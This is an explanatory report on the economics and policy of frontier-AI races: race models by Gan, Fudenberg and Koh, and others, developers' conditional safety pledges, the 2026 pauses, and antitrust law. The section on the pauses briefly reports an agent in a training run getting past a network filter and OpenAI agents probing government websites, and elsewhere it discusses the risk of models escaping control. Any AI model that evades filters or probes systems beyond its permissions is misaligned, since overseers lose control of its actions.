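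### What a lead in automated research could change

Developers use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic said in November that its models may "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. Thezvi reads the prospectus as treating this loop as the core of the business and warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve it. The OECD also says self-improving models could give a developer a lasting lead.

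A lead in automated research would not automatically last. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its models become good enough to make its research one and a half times as fast. In the next four months it makes six months' worth of progress at the old speed, while its rival makes four. The rival's research then speeds up too. The gap in capability has grown by half, but the rival is still four calendar months behind, and it stays four months behind however strong the feedback becomes, as long as it follows the same path at the same pace.

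The leader's profits would become secure only if something stopped the rival from following that path. A developer might keep its best model for its own use, so that rivals could no longer learn from it, or sell it only to chosen customers. It might use the extra revenue to buy up scarce chips. A model that does a year of work in a week could also be worth so much more than its competitors that rivals four months behind could no longer win customers back. The advantage in the chip market might go to Google or another company with its own supply, since Anthropic says it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources".

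Developers would earn rents of that kind only after the race that decides who gets them. Until then, the prospect of a lasting lead makes first place worth more, and in models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Tan, a larger gap between winning and losing makes developers hurry. Anthropic warns that new AI models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that the company was considering requiring human review of decisions in some research and development processes. Such a review would slow the work when a delay of a few months could set the company back the most.

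## 2026: How much of the risk a dominant developer would count as its own

Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $5 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point. The catastrophe would destroy the whole industry, worth $2 trillion, and cost people outside it $50 trillion. The figures are hypothetical, though $2 trillion is only about a third more than investors' valuation of Anthropic in November.

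| Who decides | Value at stake | Benefit counted | Worth $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three equal developers | $0.67 trillion | $0.67 billion | No |
| A sole developer | $2 trillion | $2 billion | No |
| Developers and outsiders together | $52 trillion | $52 billion | Yes |

A sole developer counts three times as much of the benefit as one of three rivals does, but still less than 4 percent of it. Merging the three rivals would change the decision only for precautions that cost between $0.67 billion and $2 billion. A monopolist might be worth more than the three rivals combined because it could charge higher prices, but it would have to be worth $5 trillion before it would pay for the precaution considered here. Three rivals that agreed to split the cost would fund the same precautions as a monopolist.

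The $50 trillion is a low figure for a catastrophe that kills people. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of life that implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. At that rate, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage point is worth $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion in a country of 340 million. In most of Jones's scenarios, a country could justify spending at least 1 percent of its GDP each year on reducing AI risk, even if it placed no value on future generations.

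Liability law could make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what they own. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets cannot cover the damages it might owe, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists this among the reasons firms take too little care. In the example, the catastrophe has already destroyed the developer's $2 trillion, so a $50 trillion claim adds nothing to its loss. The developer's size matters more in a smaller disaster. If an accident did $1.5 trillion of harm to outsiders and left the developer's business intact, a $2 trillion company could pay the whole bill and a $0.67 trillion company less than half. Full liability would therefore give the larger company a stronger reason to prevent such accidents.

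The same article, whose author works for a company that insures AI, proposes concentrating the risk but not development. A government would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, probably with one specialised insurer that they jointly owned. The insurer would pay for an accident at any of them, so it would have a reason to make each one more careful, though it could lose no more than its reserves.

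### What a month of delay costs

Much of the downside of caution in a race is lost time, which matters more to a developer with close rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes both this downside and the shared hazard in one model.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows several developers through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months.

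A capable model adds risk every month it is in use, and training a stronger one adds more. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. In Gan's figures, a year of this research makes every later stage 64 percent less dangerous. Slower development gives the research more time before each advance, but it also prolongs exposure to each model.

A catastrophe at any developer destroys the profits of all of them. If none happens, each developer keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. An earlier arrival improves a developer's odds of winning. Gan's central result is a hurdle, the amount by which another month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it:

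N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

Here N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, the return investors give up by waiting a month. k is the contest's sensitivity to arrival time, and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

For three developers, Gan uses an r of 0.25 percent, a k of 0.075 and a p of one half. At their racing pace, the chance of getting through the takeoff period without a catastrophe is 25 percent. If one developer slows down enough to arrive a month later, it reduces only the danger from its own models, which is a third of the total, so the chance rises to 25.7 percent, a relative gain of about 2.8 percent. The developer loses 0.25 percent because its profits arrive a month later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. The gain and the losses balance, so it has no reason to change its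 pace. Because its delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove, the hurdle is three times its total loss, or 8.3 percent a month.

A rule that slowed all three developers by a month would leave their odds of winning unchanged. It would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8 percent, in relative terms, against a loss of 0.25 percent from the delay. The industry would do best to keep slowing until another month reduced the danger by only 0.25 percent.

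| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 percent | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
| Three | 8.3 percent | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four | 10.6 percent | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25 percent | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

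Even at the rule's 0.06 percent, capability research would continue, because compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, each developer would be using more than three times as much compute for capability research as a racing developer used at the start.

With one developer, N − 1 is zero and the hurdle is r, so a monopolist would choose the same pace as the common rule. Most of the benefit of having fewer developers comes from going from two to one, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47 percentage points, compared with 22 for going from three to two and 6 for going from four to three. Armstrong and colleagues' race model also usually became safer with fewer teams, but Gan's figures suggest that a merger that leaves two close rivals removes well under half of the danger. A country that allowed a single national developer would still be in the two-developer case if another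 country had an equally strong one.

Gan also gives each developer the same amount of compute no matter how many developers there are. A merger would pool their chips, and in the model's equations, doubling a developer's compute speeds up its progress by about 41 percent at any given level of capability.

The common rule maximises the developers' joint profit, so the 6 percent chance of catastrophe is the one the companies would choose for themselves. Joint profit leaves out the losses of outsiders, who might want a lower chance, and the gains of customers, who might want better AI sooner.

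### How far the result depends on its inputs

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe with three developers is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18-month takeoff period and the number of companies, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose k so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. The formula's figures for two and four developers depend on those choices. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, with k unchanged, the chance of catastrophe with three developers would be about 49 percent.

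Gan also tried a lower starting chance of catastrophe, 25 percent. The common rule then cuts it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, and a racing developer's hurdle is about 7 times the rule's instead of 33 times. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed. If the starting chance is below about 12 percent, no value of k fits the assumption that developers spend half their compute on capability research, because they would spend more than that even without a prize.

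The starting figure also affects why fewer developers are safer. Gan's developers go faster than the rule because each ignores most of the hazard its speed creates and because each wants the prize. Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. Making each developer count all the hazard from its own research, while the contest continues, lowers it to 33 percent. The two causes strengthen each other, so the share of the gap between racing and the rule that each explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap when the starting figure is 75 percent, but only 44 percent when it is 25 percent. A monopoly would therefore help mainly by ending the contest if the danger is extreme, and slightly more by counting a larger share of the harm if the danger is moderate.

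These results concern speed and are weak evidence about who would fund safety research, because Gan fixes safety research's share of compute. They do suggest that developers would use some of the benefit of better safety research to go faster. In the model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and nobody changed pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because developers speed up in response, it falls only to 66 percent.

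### Publishing every finding

Gan also finds that developers could match the monopolist's pace without a monopoly if they all published their capability findings at once. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each developer's research would then bring forward everyone's arrival and add to everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so a developer deciding whether to do more would face the same trade-off as the whole industry. Its hurdle would fall to r, and average research effort would fall to the rule's 0.06 percent of compute.

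Gan concedes that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. Even a short delay restores part of the contest. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. With Gan's k, a four-month lead over two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 40 percent. Developers can also release a model's weights without the methods behind it. Gan's model considers only the hazard that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and leaves out the danger that other people would misuse published methods.

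### Too many firms for one prize

In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead hold the industry's total resources fixed, so each firm is smaller when there are more of them. They find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from artificial general intelligence and above which they expect to lose but race anyway.

In an invented example of how this can happen, each firm has the same chance of winning, the winner earns 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 50 if there is one.

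| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Expected share of the prize | Expected loss from catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 percent | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 4 | 30 percent | 17.5 | 15 | +2.5 |
| 5 | 35 percent | 13 | 17.5 | −4.5 |

The critical size here is four. With five firms, each would be better off if nobody raced. But if one firm dropped out, the other four would still race, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. The firm that left would expect to lose 15, compared with 4.5 if it had stayed, so it stays in. Dziuda, one of the three economists, gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Firms in Tan's "suicide region" behave the same way, but the number of firms can determine when this happens here, rather than the size of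 the prize as in Tan's model.

Giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe more likely when the number of firms is above the critical size, and less likely when it is below. The Harris School of Public Policy explains that firms with few competitors can use extra resources for safety as well as for capability. Of the race models, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that rents fund safety, though only in markets with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. It would add a competitor, but its caution could lead private firms to be more careful.

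Polborn, the third economist, had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and each additional one makes them less reckless. By that result, mergers that reduced four developers to two would make the race more dangerous, and only a merger to one would make it safer.

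Gan's results are also less uniform if every developer adds a fixed amount of danger instead of dividing a fixed total. The formula gives hurdles of 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four, so each of four developers races slightly less hard than each of three. Total risk still rises with each added developer, up to the five Gan calculated, because there are more sources of danger. One developer is therefore safer than two in all the models, but their results differ for larger numbers.

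The number of developers also affects whether one developer's restraint spreads to others. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that rivals should slow down when a company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, when developers start out level and one slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times each developer's ordinary business, where N is the number of developers. That threshold is zero for two developers, so any prize is enough, but it rises to 3 for three developers and 8 for four. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. If one of Gan's three developers makes a large cut, down to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, which achieves just over a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring.

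### When two firms slow down unaided

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once, so they cannot respond when a rival changes speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can respond at any time. They ask when such firms would practise pacing without a government making them. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability research so that safety work can keep up.

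In the model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can raise its capability at top speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

Suppose a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year while the threshold rises by half a unit. Each unit raises the firm's own profit by 8 percent and lowers its rival's by 4 percent. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 4 percent a year, and if both keep to the threshold, by about 2 percent. Both prefer keeping to the threshold when the risk of disaster above it is more than 2 percent a year. But if a leading firm slows to the threshold's speed while its rival races, it loses about 4 percentage points of annual profit growth, so it will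 slow down alone only when the risk is above 4 percent.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Can racing last? | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 percent | Yes | No |
| 2 to 4 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Above 4 percent | No | Yes |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Neither gains by speeding up if both expect pacing and know that a breach would start a race, but if both expect a race, slowing down doesn't benefit either of them.

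Firms restrain themselves only when the danger is large. A risk of 1.5 percent a year would not make either firm hold back, yet over 20 years it adds up to a 26 percent chance of disaster. Pacing also does not start if safety is too far behind, because the leader would have to wait too long for the threshold to catch up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose by three quarters of a unit a year, both cutoffs would halve, to 1 and 2 percent, because firms that kept to it would give up less growth. In Gan's model, developers respond to better safety research by speeding up. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stay at a threshold where the risk is zero, while Gan's developers always face some risk and weigh it against time.

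Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its internal progress for six months, for example, it can race during that time and build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal models could shorten that period.

Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse a merger, but their equations suggest that an owner who ran both firms in step would pace whenever the risk was above 2 percent, so there could be no needless race in the middle range. Below 2 percent, the owner would race just as the two rivals do, because it too would count only its own profits. Two firms that can see each other's progress may therefore be nearly as cautious as one. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms with any concern for losses to society would find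 pacing easier to sustain.

### Rivalry that rewards fewer mistakes

A developer in these race models takes business from its rivals by arriving early. In Tsoy's model, businesses such as travel agencies with chatbots attract their rivals' customers by making fewer mistakes, so the motive to take business from rivals leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

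If the businesses' services are similar enough, they may even spend more than would be best for the businesses, the AI supplier and the customers together. Under Tsoy's formula, the threshold for four businesses is a similarity of two thirds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison does not directly include harm that customers suffer from accidents, so the extra spending could still be worthwhile.

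The company that supplies the model also gains more from safety training when more businesses use the model, because the training benefits all of them. When there are few businesses, adding one tends to reduce total safety training because each business earns less. When there are many, the supplier does most of the training, and adding another increases the total.

Tsoy's main model has only one supplier, so it cannot show whether several AI developers would train their models more carefully than one would. But developers that sell chatbots directly to the public resemble the travel agencies. A merger between two of them might reduce the pressure to release early and weaken the incentive to fix everyday errors.

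### The case against a single developer

The race models make a single developer look safest partly because they leave out what rivals do for safety. Rivals can find each other's mistakes, and they have a commercial reason to publicise them. Suppose a developer's own tests catch 70 percent of the serious faults in its models and each of three rivals independently catches 30 percent. Together they miss about 10 percent, compared with 30 percent for the developer alone. This benefit depends on the rivals not all overlooking the same faults and on their being able to test the model, which they cannot do if the developer keeps it for internal use. Public institutes could do this work instead, but only if the monopolist gave them access.

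If there is only one developer, outsiders also have nothing to compare it with. If it says that a safety test is impractical or that a model needs no further checks, no other developer of similar systems can show otherwise. Rankings such as the AI Safety Index, which grades Anthropic above Mistral, require more than one developer.

Fewer developers may also try fewer approaches. Suppose each method of controlling very capable AI has an independent 30 percent chance of working. If three developers each try a different method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent. A monopolist could fund all three, and Arrow thought large corporations were well placed to run many projects at once. But a single group of managers would choose the projects, and work they thought hopeless might stop everywhere. Competition does not guarantee variety, though, since Delaney and Guest found areas of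 safety research that three leading companies had all largely neglected.

A government would also have less power over a sole developer. If one of four developers breaks the rules, the government can suspend it, and its customers can switch to another. Suspending the only developer would cut off every hospital and business that relied on it, so a threat to do so would be less believable.

The developer might even expect a government bailout after an accident. A likely bailout limits a firm's losses and so weakens its caution, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls charity hazard. If the $2 trillion developer expected the state to restore two thirds of its value after a disaster, it would count $0.67 billion of the precaution's benefit, the same as each of three rivals that expected no help. A government might rescue the company after a serious accident that society survived,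 but no government could do so after the worst catastrophes.

Monopoly also carries a political danger. If AI could do most paid work, the only company that had it would control much of what other people earn, and the government would depend on it for tax revenue and defence. The company could use its profits and influence to weaken the rules meant to restrain it. Nationalising it would hand the same power to whoever controlled the government. The race models leave out this harm because the only disaster they include destroys the developers' own profits.

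A common rule on speed would keep several developers in business and avoid most of these problems. It would need an authority to check how much compute each developer used for capability research. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed. The rule could also favour the leading companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbents and their rents.

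## 2025 to December 2026: Safety promises tied to rivals, pauses and antitrust law

In most race models, a developer slows down only if it expects its rivals to do the same, or if it thinks the danger is great enough to justify falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a condition like this into their safety policies.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

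In this version, published in April 2025, OpenAI also left itself room to lower its requirements, writing that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

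The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose one unguarded model gives terrorists a 2 percent yearly chance of a biological attack. A second unguarded model might raise the chance only to 2.2 percent, because a terrorist needs just one. But if each poorly monitored model has its own 2 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is almost 4 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore be much harder to meet for loss of control.

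The clause could also let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standard. If three companies block 95 percent of dangerous requests and a fourth releases a model that blocks 60 percent, the three could drop to 65 percent and still be more protective than the fourth. But a conditional promise may help developers stay careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace because each knows a breach would start a race.

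Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures those models required, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment and added an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has the appendix.

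GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's two main reasons for the change. A developer that paused alone would fall behind less responsible ones and lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since that could trigger a costly pause. A monopolist that prefers not to study its product's harm has much the same motive.

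Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He says the old promise was less firm than it looked, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

In June 2026 Anthropic again pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by a software engineer, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse.

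### Pauses without waiting for rivals

From July 2026 both companies nevertheless held back some of their own work without waiting for the whole industry.

| 2026 | Developer | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | A quarter of its production engineering projects, so that engineers could work on security |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
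| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and some risky training environments for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, until January at the earliest |

Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports the pause in engineering projects. The August entries come from the companies' own posts. According to the Press Trust of India, the September pause followed a 20 September incident in which an agent in a training run got past a network filter. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

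Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The newsletter writer Alberto describes its three stages in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then developers in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually they would coordinate to some extent with China. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

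Two days later Altman published a longer statement. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he considered slower progress an acceptable tradeoff but said that pacing did not mean stopping. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a training run will be safe, before any reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman said that older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models, but the industry now had to make development itself safe.

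In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and protection against model theft first, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company also now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. The wait does not apply to safety research.

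This waiting period responds to the possibility of full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend the wait. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

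Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it proposed a limit, which could rise over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and a requirement that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold of ability. OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

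OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives the three words that come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, so rivals could not yet use them to verify an agreement.

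### How much the pauses cost

The companies kept competing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. It released two more models in November, ten days before its shares began trading. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a Washington Post report that both companies had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

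Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the second essay, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and will recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

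Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day when pre-training begins. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already told investors about the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The longer hold on Mythos, from February to June, may have set Anthropic back more. Amodei later wrote that the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

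### Four explanations

The pauses could reflect spare money, fear after incidents, concern about lawsuits, or a wish for rules that would burden smaller competitors. Each explanation predicts somewhat different behaviour.

| Explanation | Expected behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spare money | The richest developers pause most | OpenAI paused after a year of large losses, while Google kept releasing new models |
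| Fear after incidents | Pauses follow incidents and stop the work that went wrong | OpenAI's pauses fit well, and Anthropic's delay fits less well |
| Concern about lawsuits | Companies keep a record of precautions and seek protection from liability | Both publicised their pauses, but Amodei opposed weaker liability |
| Burdening smaller rivals | Companies ask for costly rules that apply to everyone | Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier developers |

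Anthropic could easily afford the delay. If its next model would raise revenue by a fifth, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.6 billion in sales at the third quarter's pace, or just over 1 percent of the cash and investments the company held in mid-2026. The prospectus disclosed the delay on 26 October, before the listing on 19 November, so the listing did not make the delay possible. Money raised earlier from investors may have, and the company could also expect to raise more.

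The bigger loss is to the company's position. Under Gan's figures for three equal developers, arriving six weeks late would cut one developer's chance of winning the prize for leadership from 33 to 31 percent. Being rich gives a company no special protection against that loss. Google, whose profits are far more secure, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Postponing a training run also frees chips, so the delay may have reduced Anthropic's need to rent expensive computing power at short notice. If so, the delay cost less than it appears to have, though Amodei gives only security and alignment as reasons for it.

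Fear after incidents may explain OpenAI's pauses. Its engineering pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and moved engineers to security, and its September pause followed another escape. If fear is the main cause, the pauses and OpenAI's extra compute for safety work may not outlast the incidents. Amodei says that Anthropic's delay "was not caused by any safety incidents", in UA.News's translation, and La Nación reports that he added there was no credible concern that one had happened. A company can still learn from a rival's accident, and Amodei's September essay used the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger.

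Fear could also explain a pause in a race where every developer is self-interested. In the worked example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm slows down alone if the yearly risk of disaster above the safety threshold exceeds 4 percent. On that reading, developers paused because they had come to think the danger was larger, and they would race again if they came to think it smaller, however high their profits were.

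**Concern about lawsuits.** American courts usually ask whether a company took reasonable care, and a documented pause is evidence that it did. Grande (2026) notes that both companies pointed to their voluntary pauses on 30 November when they asked for tighter rules. A company mainly trying to avoid lawsuits would probably want a law that protected it from being sued if it complied. But thezvi quotes Amodei asking for companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI regulation.

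**Burdening smaller rivals.** In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry shaping its own regulation to suit itself. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, doubts the charge and thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely hold a different view of the technology.

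The charge has an economic basis. A rule that costs every developer $200 million a year would take 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its latest pace, but 10 percent for a company with $2 billion in sales. But Diario TI reports that Amodei's law would not apply to smaller companies. The waiting period would also slow the leaders, which have the most to gain from using a powerful new model to build the next one.

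A company trying to join the frontier would still face the rules once it got there, and a wait that applies to everyone tends to keep the current leaders ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies to such critics that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the argument over AI is public, UA.News reports. But part of the argument over AI was private too. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

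The evidence suggests that OpenAI paused mainly out of fear. Anthropic's delay probably required both spare money and leaders who wanted to use it this way. The capture theory better explains why a company would campaign for a law than why it would postpone its own model, though a delay can make the campaign more convincing.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

OpenAI had been asking for cooperation for at least a year. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports a post in which the company urged frontier laboratories to share safety research and agree on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". Sharing research and slowing a race both reduce the shared risk, but US antitrust law treats them very differently.

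Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own product, but competitors who agree to delay theirs together look like a cartel. Suppose four developers agree to release nothing new for three months. This reduces the pressure to skip tests, but it also lets them sell their old models for longer and save money on training while customers wait. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the companies want safety or profit, and a good motive would not necessarily make the agreement legal.

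On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (which makes Musk's Grok models) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want an injunction and triple damages. For example, if a court found that 10 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for three months, the harm would be $60 million and the award $180 million.

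The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote on 12 September that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

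The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since similar behaviour by competitors is usually not enough under American law. Google's four releases in the autumn make a binding promise to slow down harder to believe. Even so, the suit exposes a problem for developers who want rivals to hold back. They have to persuade one another that they will hold back too, and the statements they make to do this are also evidence for a plaintiff who suspects collusion.

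Officials have given little support to an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from competition. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

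According to an analysis published by Mondaq, a legal news site, the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Its model could be a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC judged that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. That statement concerned facts such as the signature of an attack, and not competitors' prices, output or plans. The same distinction separates the main kinds of AI cooperation:

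| Conduct | Likely position under American competition law |
|---|---|
| One developer tells others about a dangerous flaw or a new kind of attack | Usually lawful |
| Developers test models together | Lawful if the arrangement is reasonably necessary for safety and leaves out commercial plans |
| One developer postpones its own model | Lawful |
| Developers agree on release dates, training budgets or a common pause | Legally risky |
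| Congress makes every developer wait | Lawful, because the government decides |

Guidance would not remove the risk in the fourth row, because private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* could still sue even where the Justice Department had said it would not. Only Congress can create an exemption, but developers do not need one for safety work in general. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division before Woodward, says the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

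The White House accord of 29 September avoids the antitrust problem by not covering how fast companies develop AI. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Each company can keep these promises without discussing its plans with the others. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it adds no protection for a developer that slows down while its rivals do not.

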